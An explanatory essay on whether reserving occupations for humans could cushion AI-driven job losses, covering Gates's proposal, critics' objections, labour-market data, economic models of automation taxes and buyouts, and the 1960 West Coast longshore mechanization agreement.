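# Can reserving existing occupations for humans cushion AI-driven job losses?

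## What it means to reserve a job for people

In his August 2026 essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed that societies keep some jobs for people even after machines become able to do them. He called such work "Human Reserved". A job reservation is a rule that certain work must be done by a human even where a machine could do it. The practice is much older than his term for it. Unions were bargaining over the size of dock gangs and train crews long before computers, and states have licensed doctors and barbers for generations. Gates's proposal is meant for a larger problem. He expects AI to take over work in law, medicine, customer service, software and manufacturing within about a decade, and to leave far fewer jobs than exist today unless governments act.

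Gates compares reserving jobs for people to keeping nature reserves, where people could build but choose not to because they would lose too much. His main example is the care his father received before dying of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In the late stages, paid carers looked after him day and night, and they knew when he was hungry even when his father could not tell them. Gates thinks no robot could or should have done that work. He also argues that a robot should not tell a patient she has an incurable disease, even though it is technically possible. In cases like these, the human presence is valuable in itself, so a better machine does not weaken the argument. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) contrasts this with the usual case for keeping a "human in the loop", which depends on machines making mistakes and weakens as they make fewer.

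Gates also has an economic reason for reserving jobs, which is that some people cannot easily change occupations. He doubts that anyone can tell a 55-year-old who has spent his whole career in construction to work in a care home and expect him to find it fulfilling.

The two grounds lead to two kinds of rule, which Gates distinguished in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*. A permanent reservation keeps the work human with no end date. A transitional reservation ends once the current workers have retired or moved on; Gates mentioned manufacturing workers late in their careers. He said humans are clearly better suited to childcare and jury service. He would not ban AI completely in education and health care, and would let a protected profession use it to get more done. His essay also suggests phasing AI into some occupations over years or decades.

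Gates told Axios that in a "very extreme form" he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs initially, and added, "But that's as high as I can get." This is a rough personal estimate of the upper limit, and it would still leave most jobs unreserved. He told GeekWire that he had talked the problem through with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had looked at shorter workdays and earlier retirement as ways to spread the remaining work, so part of the 40% may come from sharing work out rather than from keeping machines away from it. No government had adopted such a scheme at the end of August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’*.

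### What exactly a rule protects

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because "job" can mean a kind of work, a person's position, or a slot on a rota. A supermarket that buys checkouts that need no cashier illustrates most of these meanings.

The shop might promise its present cashiers their posts for life and hire no more. This is called grandfathering, which means that people who already hold a job keep their protection while new rules apply to everyone who comes later. The present cashiers are incumbents, and the people who would have joined them in later years are entrants. As incumbents retire or quit, the shop leaves their posts empty, so the workforce shrinks by attrition, without dismissals. Or the shop could offer a buyout, which gives the cashiers money or guaranteed security in return for accepting the machines. A buyout doesn't require reserving any jobs, since the machines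 do the work and the workers get a share of the savings. If the union wins a clause that keeps one cashier beside every automatic till, critics will call it featherbedding, their name for rules that require more workers than the work needs. People can dispute that label, since the cashier may deter thieves and help customers who cannot read the screen.

A rule can attach to four different things, and they behave differently when the technology improves.

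A rule that reserves work for people can protect an occupation. In a place that licenses hairdressers, nobody may cut hair for pay without a licence, and a machine cannot get one. The rule benefits existing hairdressers as well as newcomers who can afford the training, but it does not fix the number of hairdressers.

Reserving a job can protect specific workers, as the supermarket's promise to its current cashiers does. This protection is strong, but it ends when they leave.

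Reserving a job for people can mean requiring a set number of workers through a staffing rule, in law or in a contract. For example, a town may require two lifeguards at the pool whenever it is open. When one quits, the town must hire another, so the rule also helps people entering the occupation. But the rule applies only while the pool is open, so a town that finds two lifeguards too expensive can shorten the hours.

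Reserving work for people can also mean protecting a decision. For example, a bank's software may score mortgage applications while a loan officer has to approve any refusal. This arrangement, called human sign-off, keeps a person responsible for the decision but doesn't keep many people employed, because one officer can sign many refusals in a day if the software has already processed the applications.

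Gates's examples fall into three of the four categories. Jury service is a decision, childcare is an occupation, and the ageing construction worker is a named worker (or a large group of them). A government that wrote a single "Human Reserved" law covering all of them would have to specify which category it meant in each case.

### Where law already requires a person

A government that wanted to reserve jobs for people could build on existing laws. *Human-by-Law* (2026), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sorts existing legal requirements into five kinds. The first determines who may act. Occupational licences, for example, are government permits that people need to do certain kinds of work lawfully. Rinehart regards them as the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot qualify on its own. The second determines who must be present, as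 with the two-person crew on American freight trains, where European countries have gone down to one. The third determines who decides, so a doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. The fourth determines who controls the machine. Airliners, for instance, fly largely on automated systems but must still carry a pilot and a copilot. The fifth determines who bears responsibility, so company officers must certify regulatory filings and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

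Rinehart estimates that around a fifth of jobs require formal certification. Gates's upper limit for reserved jobs, 40%, is roughly double that. The comparison gives some sense of how large such a reserve would be, but it is loose because a licence determines who does the work without stopping employers from needing less of it.

Most of these rules also have an official purpose other than saving jobs. Copilots are required for safety, and an officer's signature gives regulators someone to punish. These purposes make the rules easier to defend today but leave them vulnerable as automation improves. If automated flight becomes safer with one pilot than with two, safety becomes a reason to remove the copilot, and anyone who wants to keep the job must argue openly that it is worth having for its own sake. Gates is unusual in already making that argument. Meanwhile, legislators are adding requirements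 aimed at AI itself, for example in insurance decisions.

### Etzioni's objections

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, answered Gates within days in GeekWire. He agrees with much of Gates's diagnosis and thinks it is defensible to reserve for people the moments when "a human being is the point." He rejects reserving jobs on economic grounds, arguing that freezing headcount because workers have nowhere else to go protects their jobs for a while but makes the service more expensive in the meantime.

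His second objection concerns care, the field where Gates's case is most appealing. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,000 openings in the occupation every year through 2034. A third of home care aides are immigrants, and tighter immigration enforcement threatens that supply. In a market with no spare people, a rule that reserves care for humans ends up reserving it for the families who can outbid the rest. Gates's father had his carers, Etzioni points out, because someone could pay them to be there. He would rather pay for enough aides to cover the hours that need a person and give the remaining hours to machines. (He discloses that he sits on the board of ElliQ, which makes a companion device for old people living alone.)

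Etzioni's alternative is to tax labour and capital equally. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker every year, but can write off a robot in the first year. Etzioni would end that difference and spend the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs. Gates also wants to tax robots, so they mostly agree on this, but Etzioni opposes Gates's further idea of taxing tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill. He argues that tokens measure computing rather than lost jobs, and that a school class learning calculus with an AI tutor may use more of them than a model that has replaced a 40-person call centre.

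On care, Gates's proposal withstands this objection better than it first appears to. Gates already allows the boundary to differ between countries, and says that Japan, with too few young people to look after its old, might welcome a robot carer. The shortage Etzioni describes also exists in a labour market with 4.1% unemployment. If AI removes jobs on the scale Gates expects, many more people will be looking for work, and some of them will take care jobs, particularly if the pay rises. But this reply only partly helps Gates, because it assumes that displaced workers will move into care, and he himself doubts that a 55-year-old builder will do so.

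The arithmetic on taxes supports Gates. He describes a $20-an-hour worker who loses her job to a $10-an-hour robot. American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, so the worker costs about $21.50. With the same levy, the robot would cost about $10.80, still half as much. Ending the early write-off would narrow the gap further without closing it. Equal taxation would change the choice for employers who are nearly indifferent between a person and a machine, and there may be many of them at first, but it would do little once machines are far cheaper.

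A reserved job stays with a human however much cheaper a machine would be. For as long as the rule lasts, customers, taxpayers or shareholders pay the difference, which grows each year that machines get cheaper. In defending his robot tax, Gates accepts some inefficiency to keep people in work, and the same reasoning has to justify reserving jobs. Whether the inefficiency stays small depends on how many jobs are reserved and for how long, and he has not settled either.

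The two men's agreement is narrow. Both would have a human deliver a terminal diagnosis, but that conversation takes perhaps half an hour, and reserving it saves very few jobs. Keeping large numbers of people in work would require reserving jobs for economic reasons, a justification Etzioni rejects. Economists have tried to work out formally when the benefits of such temporary protection exceed its costs.

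### Who is losing work so far

Displacement means the loss of work, or of openings for work, because a machine does the task instead. The loss of openings matters most at present.

Etzioni cites a Stanford finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would otherwise be. The figure comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who use payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sort occupations into fifths by how far language models could do their tasks. Between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young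 workers at the start, then, the exposed occupations have 89 and would have had 110 if they had kept pace. That is the 19% shortfall. By the same measure it was 15% a year earlier. (Earlier versions of the study led with 13% and 16%, which came from statistical models that adjusted for shocks to particular firms.)

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide displacement. Young workers have lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and much less because firms let them go.

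The researchers do not claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

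Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, interprets the job market differently. In *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), he reports that recent graduates were the target of 12.6% of American job postings in late 2025, up from 11.7% in late 2022. He argues that this share should have fallen if AI were destroying entry-level work. But his figure covers every occupation, so it can rise while young people's job prospects worsen in the exposed ones. It also counts advertisements, whereas the payroll records count people actually at work. The payroll records are probably the better guide for this question, although ADP's clients are not a perfect sample of the country. In Canada, official figures cited by Canadian HR Reporter show that vacancies for people with under three years' experience fell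 in the year to early 2026, while those for people with five years or more rose.

Transitional reservations protect incumbents, but not the people who would have been hired after them. In an office of 100 clerks, for example, five might leave each year and be replaced by five beginners. If the employer adopts AI, promises never to dismiss a clerk, and stops hiring, 50 clerks will remain after ten years. Nobody will have lost a job, but 50 people who would have become clerks will not have been hired. They cannot complain of dismissal, collect severance or vote in the clerks' union, and most will never know which post would have been theirs. The promise may even reduce hiring further, because an employer who cannot dismiss staff later has a reason to hire fewer now.

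The Stanford data suggest that many American employers are already keeping their current workers while hiring fewer new ones, though no rule requires it. A law that protected only current workers would therefore protect the group that has suffered least so far. To help new entrants, a rule has to keep jobs open after their holders leave, which means protecting an occupation or a headcount. The cost of that protection does not fall as today's workers retire.

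### Four tests

Rules that kept work for people have a long record on docks, railways and elsewhere, and four tests help in judging them.

The most important test is what happened to workers. The effects on incumbents and entrants should be assessed separately, because a rule can look generous while it shuts the next generation out of a trade. The next test is the cost in productivity and prices, including who paid it, since a cost to a shipping line's shareholders differs from a cost to everyone who buys imported goods.

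The third test is whether employers can evade the rule. They might move the work, rename it, or keep a person in the room with nothing to do. The questions Gates leaves open include how to stop companies from getting around the rules and using robots anyway, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another does not.

The last test is political durability, which means different things for the two kinds of reservation. A permanent reservation fails if the next government repeals it. A transitional one can also fail by lasting too long, when the workers it was meant for have retired but other people have found a reason to keep it.

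## What economic models say about protecting current workers

Economists have rarely modelled laws that reserve jobs for humans. They have more often studied temporary taxes on machines to slow automation. Their argument for these taxes is similar to the argument for reserving jobs temporarily: some workers cannot easily move to other work and need time.

Economic models of automation generally start from a case against slowing it. Replacing a clerk with a cheaper machine normally raises total output, so a government could allow the replacement, tax part of the employer's saving, and pay the clerk enough to leave her no worse off. Slowing automation makes sense only if something prevents that payment, or if firms adopt machines so quickly that even the people who gain from them would be better off with slower adoption. The models differ mainly in which of these problems they assume, and a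 reader who doubts that the problem exists has little reason to accept the policy that follows from it.

### Workers who cannot change occupation

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into routine workers, whom robots can replace, and non-routine workers, who become more productive as robots get cheaper. People choose their group before they start work, at a training cost that differs from person to person, and cannot switch later. Because robots get cheaper every decade, the labour force always includes people who chose routine work years ago, when robots were more expensive.

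The government in this model wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what they do or how many hours they work. If it offered a generous credit to anyone earning $30,000, an engineer could earn that amount in a few hours a week and claim the credit too, so the government has to keep the credit small. A tax on robots keeps routine wages higher and the engineer's wages lower than they would otherwise be. She would then have to work longer to earn $30,000, which gives her less reason to claim the credit and lets the government offer a larger one. The drawback is that the tax makes firms produce a little less efficiently.

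In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It drops to zero once the workers who were in the labour force at the start have retired. (The three economists' summary for VoxEU gives 7%, 3% and 1%.) These rates are low. The American tax system already taxed robots at an effective 1.8% after the 2017 reform, and no firm that expected a large saving from a robot would cancel it over another three percentage points. The tax also has a different purpose from the one Gates proposed in 2017, which was meant to replace the tax revenue lost with routine jobs. In the model, no revenue needs replacing because automation raises the total.

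The tax ends because some young people would keep training for routine work if the government went on supporting routine pay. The best plan therefore treats current workers more generously than new entrants, which is effectively grandfathering. But Rebelo and colleagues point out that in 2038 there will be a new group of mid-career routine workers who can no longer switch, and the government will be tempted to tax robots again to help them. Young people who expect this have less reason to avoid routine work. A government would face the same temptation to extend a transitional reservation whenever its end date approached.

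The model's result also depends on young people knowing which occupations are safe. That was a fair assumption for factory robots and filing software, but it is weaker if AI spreads through law, medicine and programming within a decade, as Gates expects. The American payroll records suggest that young workers in exposed occupations are the ones who have fared worse so far.

### Workers who move slowly and cannot borrow

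Many displaced workers can change occupation, but it takes them years, and they need something to live on in the meantime. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) models displaced workers who find new work slowly and can borrow little while they look.

Suppose automation lowers a clerk's income by $10,000 this year and raises it by $11,000 two years from now, once she has a new job in a richer economy. She comes out slightly ahead if she can borrow at 3%, but otherwise she has to cut back on food and rent now, and the later gain may not make up for it. Firms don't take this into account when they decide whether to automate. They discount future cost reductions at the market interest rate, which is much lower than the rate at which a worker with no savings discounts future income, so they automate too much and too early. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that the best pace of automation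 is considerably slower than the market's and that slowing down brings meaningful welfare gains. A government would want to slow automation for efficiency alone, even if it did not care about inequality.

The argument depends on the government being unable to get enough money to displaced workers while their incomes are low. If it lent to them or paid generous benefits early on, it would have less reason to interfere with automation.

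Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, calculate how large a temporary tax on automation should be. Their model divides the economy into islands, each representing a kind of job. All workers start equally skilled and equally paid. Then a machine arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Pay there falls to the cost of the machine plus any tax on it, because no employer will pay a person more than that. Pay on the other islands rises. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a steady rate as they find openings or learn new skills, and in the long run everybody earns more than before.

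For each year *t*, their formula for the best tax rate on the machines is:

$$\tau_t=\sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar\chi_t}-1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right)$$

The fraction on the left is the total pay of the workers on island *x* (their number, ℓ, times their wage, *w*) divided by what firms spend on the machines, *m*. The middle bracket measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person, which depends on how far their income has fallen and whether they can save, borrow or share the risk. The right-hand bracket is the percentage by which their wage falls when firms use 1% more machines, *k*.

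Some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose the workers on a disrupted island earn twice as much in total as firms spend on the machines, a dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and 1% more machines lowers their pay by 0.2%. Their part of the sum is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or a tax of 8%. Some years later half of them have left and firms spend twice as much on machines. The first number has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and the tax falls with it to 2%. Eventually everyone has left and the tax is zero. (Workers on the undisturbed islands enter the sum too. They gain from the machines and need an extra dollar less, which raises the tax somewhat.)

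Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of American clerical, sales, production and transport jobs after 1985. People who held such jobs in 1985 had 16% less income growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The two economists infer from this that only about 2.7% of the affected workers moved to unaffected work each year. In their detailed results, the best starting tax is 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can save and share risk; in the introduction, it is 7.5% to 10% for the decade after 1985. With no tax, automation leaves the disrupted workers 1% to 3% worse off over the whole transition and everyone else 8% better off. The tax makes the disrupted workers better off by two to four percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by one to two.

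One of their results comes close to supporting a reservation. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the machines out completely for about five years, so that people can build up savings and start moving to other work before their pay falls. But this block has a known end, and it comes at the beginning, when the machines are barely cheaper than people and employers give up little by waiting.

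A second version of the model includes the side effect that workers whose wages the government props up have less reason to look for other work. As a result, the tax has to fall faster, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy for the machines by 2020, to reward workers for leaving. The side effect would be stronger if jobs were guaranteed until retirement, because workers would then have no reason to leave.

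The formula also applies to removing an existing protection. Colombia cut its average effective tariffs by about 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Workers left the exposed industries at about 3% a year, and Lehr and Restrepo calculate that, at that rate, tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level in 2000. Cuts as fast as Colombia's would have been justified only if workers had left at about 20% a year. The government had planned a gradual reform but sped it up, partly because it feared that opponents would stop a slow one halfway. A job reservation designed to end gradually would face the same risk.

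### The queue for retraining

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the same amount of automation at different speeds. AI eventually takes over 35% of all labour tasks. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of that total in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path. Displacement peaks at about 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast path.

Displaced workers need instructors, course places, credentials and help with moving, all of which are in limited supply. In the main scenario, the economy can bring at most 2.6% of the workforce back into jobs each year. Without a queue, a worker takes just under ten months on average to return to work. As the queue grows, workers wait longer, and those who do find new jobs enter their new line of work alongside many others, which lowers pay there. Eventually a worker may be better off claiming disability benefit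 or retiring early. Levy Yeyati calibrates the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently on the slow path, to match an American survey from January 2024. The share rises to 26% on the fast path.

Faster adoption also brings the gains from AI sooner. The fast path is worth its extra cost if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2% once adoption is complete. This threshold values the free time of people who stop working at 58% of their pay. If only market output counts, the threshold is 12%. In two scenarios based on OECD estimates, productivity rises by 4.1% and 9.4%, so the fast path is worth its extra cost only in the optimistic scenario, and only if free time is counted.

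Employers ignore part of this cost. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more person at the peak of the slow path costs the others in the queue a combined 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years if the displacement happens five years later. A firm that does not pay for this loss may automate at the worst moment, even though waiting would be better for the country.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured how many people a country can retrain in a year, so Levy Yeyati has to assume a figure. Doubling that figure lowers the 7.2% threshold to 3.4%, and halving it raises the threshold to 9%. The share of work that AI takes over matters as much. If it is 25% instead of 35%, the threshold falls to 3.8%. In a February 2026 draft, Levy Yeyati argued that there is a single best speed of AI adoption, slower than the market's, and that better retraining raises it, so a country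 that invests in retraining can adopt AI sooner. The November version compares particular speeds and does not claim to find the best one.

The model implies that reservations work better when they spread displacement over time. Attrition does this well, because a clerk who stays until she retires never joins the queue of displaced workers. A reservation that ends for a whole occupation on one date can concentrate displacement instead. If 200,000 drivers lose their protection on the same day and employers have the machines ready, the rule will have delayed the drivers' displacement only to produce the kind of rush that Levy Yeyati warns about.

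### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that excessive automation can hurt firm owners as well as workers, because workers are also customers.

In the model, identical firms in one industry each choose what share of their tasks to automate with AI. Automating a task saves a firm the difference between the wage and the cost of AI, but tasks get harder to automate as the firm automates more of them. Displaced workers replace part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and the industry loses the spending that came from the part they don't replace. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the lost spending. In an industry of ten firms, its rivals bear nine-tenths of that loss.

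Let *s* be the saving per task, ℓ the lost spending per task, *N* the number of firms, and *k* a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. If the firms could commit to a common plan, they would choose a smaller share, (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, so the saving is 70% of the wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's goods and recover 30% of the pay they lose, so the lost spending is 0.5 × 70%, or 35%, of the wage. With a very large number of firms, the industry therefore automates about twice as much as it would under the common plan.

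Knowing about the problem doesn't stop a firm from automating, because a firm that holds back gives up its own saving and still suffers from its rivals' layoffs. Neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes this choice. The basic income adds the same amount to spending whatever the firm does, and the tax takes the same share of profits whether the firm automates or not. A tax on each automated task does work if it equals ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost spending that falls on rivals. If the saving per task is smaller than the lost spending, the best amount of automation is zero, and a ban would work as well as a tax.

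This argument depends largely on assuming that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption and find that the problem disappears once owners spend a share ℓ/*s* of their profits there. In their example that share is one half, which would be a lot for a single industry but is easier to imagine in a whole economy. Owners who don't spend their profits on one industry's goods spend them on something else, including data centres, and central banks can cut interest rates when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would reduce spending in all of them. They are right about the lost wages, but spending from the extra profits would spread across industries too.

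The telltale sign of this effect would be profits falling during mass layoffs, but the paper acknowledges that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale. In its model, the effect reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, and firms then automate too little.

### Paying people without slowing the machines

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) ask how to compensate people who lose out from AI without interfering with its adoption. They sort workers into three groups by their relation to AI. The first does work that AI can take over, such as customer service or routine coding. The second builds AI and has skills that are also in demand elsewhere in the economy. The third, which includes doctors, teachers and many managers, works alongside AI without building it.

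People who compete with AI still find work, but their pay falls as AI improves, because the price of AI sets a ceiling on their wages. The pay of doctors and teachers rises in line with total output, and the pay of AI builders rises faster. Since output grows, a tax on the builders can finance payments that leave every group better off than before AI. If the government wants only to keep the workers who compete with AI at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because a smaller share of a much larger income is enough. If it wants those workers to keep their share of national output, the rate must keep rising.

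In a model where a single company controls AI, the company charges more, so firms adopt less AI and displace fewer people. Wages fall less for workers who compete with AI, but total output is lower. Reserving a broad range of jobs for humans would probably have similar effects, but there would be no monopoly profit to tax.

Jackson and Kanik's model leaves out the kinds of obstacles that the other models rely on. People move between jobs without delay, they work just as much when taxes rise, and the government can direct taxes and payments to the right groups. Slowing AI down could hardly look attractive under those conditions, so the model does not refute the other papers. The disagreement is about what a real government can do, especially whether it can find the people who have lost out.

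Lehr and Restrepo write that there would be no reason to tax the technology if the state could pay disrupted workers directly. They doubt that it can, citing American experience with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Officials have to certify who qualifies, which is slow and partly a matter of judgement. Payments under the programme rose by less than a cent for each dollar of labour income lost to import competition.

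A transitional reservation, which protects only current workers, requires the government to know who those workers are. If it promises today's truck drivers their jobs until retirement, it needs a list of them, and it could use that list to send them money instead. This removes the best argument for reserving jobs, which is that the government can't tell whom to pay. The list would still miss people whom automation hurts indirectly, such as the owner of a roadside café or a teenager who had hoped to drive a truck, although a reservation for current drivers wouldn't help the teenager either.

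The preceding analysis concerns a transition in which other work still exists. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers a future in which AI can do every essential task. It concludes that lasting reductions in inequality would then have to come from spreading capital income more widely, for example through a basic income funded by capital taxes.

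### Why a ban differs from a tax

A job reservation is a ban on using the machine for certain work, and results about taxes do not carry over to it automatically.

Unlike a ban, a tax on automation raises money from every firm that automates anyway, and the government can give that money to displaced workers.

A tax also blocks only the automation that saves little, while a ban blocks all of it. With a $2,000 tax, a firm that would save $1,000 a year from a machine gives up the idea, but a firm that would save $30,000 goes ahead. Lehr and Restrepo make a related comparison between taxing a technology and having it improve more slowly. A small tax reduces output very little because it keeps out only machines that would barely have saved money. Slower progress gives workers the same relief, but it makes every machine in use more expensive than it could have been and raises no revenue. They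 estimate that welfare would have been 0.42% lower if the technology behind routine automation had advanced at half the speed, even with no automation tax in place. A ban is not the same as slower progress, but it also gives up large savings along with small ones and raises no revenue to share out.

A ban also costs more as AI gets cheaper. The saving the firm gives up approaches the worker's whole wage, and can exceed it if AI would also have done the work better or let the firm serve more customers.

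Bans have some advantages over taxes on automation. An inspector can see whether there is a pharmacist behind the counter, while a tax authority would have to work out how much of a firm's work AI does, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge is a practical difficulty. A ban also remains effective when AI becomes very cheap, unlike a percentage tax. If the retraining system can take only so many people a year, a cap on the number of jobs automated suits the problem better than a tax. A government could combine the two approaches by selling a fixed number of permits to automate, which would limit automation and raise revenue. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued robot permits in their survey of proposals.

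### The price of one reserved job

In an illustrative example, a worker costs her employer $60,000 a year, and AI could do her job for $10,000. If she lost the job, the best one she could find would pay $40,000. She has 15 years left until retirement, and the interest rate is 3%.

Reserving the job costs the employer $50,000 a year in forgone savings, while losing it would cost the worker $20,000 a year. Over 15 years, those amounts are worth about $597,000 and $239,000 in today's money. With a buyout, the employer could pay her the $239,000 and there would still be about $358,000 for the two of them to share. If they split it evenly, she would receive about $418,000 in total and be about $179,000 better off than if the law had protected her old job.

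Now suppose AI costs $55,000, and so saves only $5,000 a year. Reserving the job would cost about $60,000 in total, while the worker would still lose $239,000 if she were replaced, so keeping her is about $179,000 cheaper. Without a rule reserving the job, the employer would replace her because it would save the $5,000 a year and would not bear her loss.

| Yearly cost of AI | Cost of reserving the job | Worker's loss if displaced | Cheaper course |
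|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $597,000 | $239,000 | Buyout, by $358,000 |
| $55,000 | $60,000 | $239,000 | Keeping her, by $179,000 |
| $55,000, falling by a fifth each year | $483,000 | $239,000 | Buyout, by $244,000 |

Replacing the worker with AI leaves her and her employer better off combined if the AI costs less than $40,000, the pay in her next-best job, and worse off if it costs more. Her present wage affects how much each of them gains or loses, but not whether they gain together.

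A ban keeps her in the job in every case. A tax of $20,000 a year on using AI for this job would do better. If AI costs $10,000, the employer pays $30,000 including the tax and still automates, and the tax revenue exactly covers the worker's loss. If AI costs $55,000, the total is $75,000 and the employer keeps her. The tax authority does not need to know what AI costs. Giving the worker a right to her job that she is free to sell has the same effect, because an employer that stands to save $60,000 will not offer her $239,000. The highest starting tax in Lehr and Restrepo's results, 16%, would add $1,600 to the cost of the $10,000 AI, and the employer would still automate. A tax alone would have to be 500% to keep this worker in her job.

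A full buyout also solves the problem of lost spending in the layoff model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that severance pay reduces this problem but eliminates it only if it replaces all the lost income, as $20,000 a year would here.

In the table's last row, AI starts at $55,000, when keeping the worker is clearly right, and its price falls by a fifth each year. By the third year it costs $35,200, so the best plan is to keep her for two years and then buy her out. A reservation that makes sense when it becomes law may therefore be wasteful before the next election. Keeping it for the full 15 years costs about $483,000, twice what she would lose without it. These figures cover only the current worker. Reserving the post permanently, with AI at $10,000, costs about $1.67 million, much of it from keeping the post for people who could have trained for something else.

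The example favors buyouts by assuming that she can find another job. If she never worked again, she would lose her entire wage, about $716,000, and keeping her would be cheaper by $119,000. That difference is what the employer would have spent on AI over the 15 years, so it shrinks towards zero as AI gets cheaper. The $716,000 figure also assumes that her free time is worth nothing. If it is valued at 58% of her pay, the figure Levy Yeyati uses, her loss falls to about $301,000 and the buyout is again cheaper. The purely financial case for a reservation is therefore weak even when no other work is available.

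A stronger case would have to rest on benefits of work that the example leaves out, such as company, skill, a reason to get up, and other people's respect. To reverse the result with AI at $10,000, the worker would have to value these benefits at $30,000 a year more in her present job than in the next one. That seems high for many office workers, but it might not be for Gates's 55-year-old builder, whose next job would be in a care home. He is in a better position to judge than a legislature, and a buyout that he can refuse leaves the decision to him.

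The calculation also shows only that there is enough money to compensate the worker, and assumes that whoever promises to pay her will do so. An employer that promises $20,000 a year for 15 years may go bankrupt in the fourth, and a government that promises a pension top-up may lose an election. A worker who suspects this will prefer the reservation, however wasteful, because the job pays her every month and she can see whether she still has it. Paying her in advance would remove this worry, but few employers can pay a whole workforce several years' wages at once. Longshoremen on the American West Coast had to solve this problem when they gave up their work rules in exchange for money.

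## The West Coast dock agreement that bought out work rules

In October 1960, the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships on the American West Coast sold most of their work rules to the shipping companies. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), under its founding president, Harry Bridges, negotiated the deal with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers. Under this Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the employers paid a fixed sum every year into a fund that both sides ran, so the longshoremen did not depend on any one company surviving long enough to keep a promise. By 1971, however, the fund was not large enough.

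### The rules before 1960

Most general cargo then travelled as separate sacks, crates and barrels. A winch lifted them in slings between the dock and the ship, and men in the hold stacked or unstacked them by hand. From 1937 the contract limited many sling loads to 2,100 pounds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966) describes two other practices that used a lot of labour. When cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to set it down on the pier and move it to another pallet before it could go onto the ship. Each hatch also had eight men in the hold, four of whom rested while the other four worked. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a short history of the San Francisco docks, reports that the resting men drank coffee and played cards, and that most jobs needed no more than four men at a time.

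Longshoremen had won these conditions after 1934. Before the strike of that year, hiring bosses picked men from a crowd at the pier, and could sell jobs or pass over union members. The strike replaced this system with a hiring hall that gave jobs first to whoever had worked least. Boyden writes in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* that hundreds of brief stoppages in the following years gave the men control over how they worked. He concedes that some of the rules duplicated work but considers this the employers' problem. The rules were only partly featherbedding, though some critics applied the word to all of them. Repacking a pallet did little except use up hours, but the load limit spared men's backs.

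Machines came to the docks despite the rules. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, unloading a ship full of bagged sugar took 6,650 hours of labour, but the job took 1,000 when sugar began to arrive in bulk in 1942.

By 1957 the union's leaders had decided to sell their work rules. Expensive cargo handling was driving coastal freight onto trucks and railways, according to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979). The leaders also feared that if they refused all change, the government would step in and leave them with worse terms. They had few allies. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two national union federations, had expelled the ILWU in 1950 on charges of communist domination, and the government had tried three times to deport the Australian-born Bridges.

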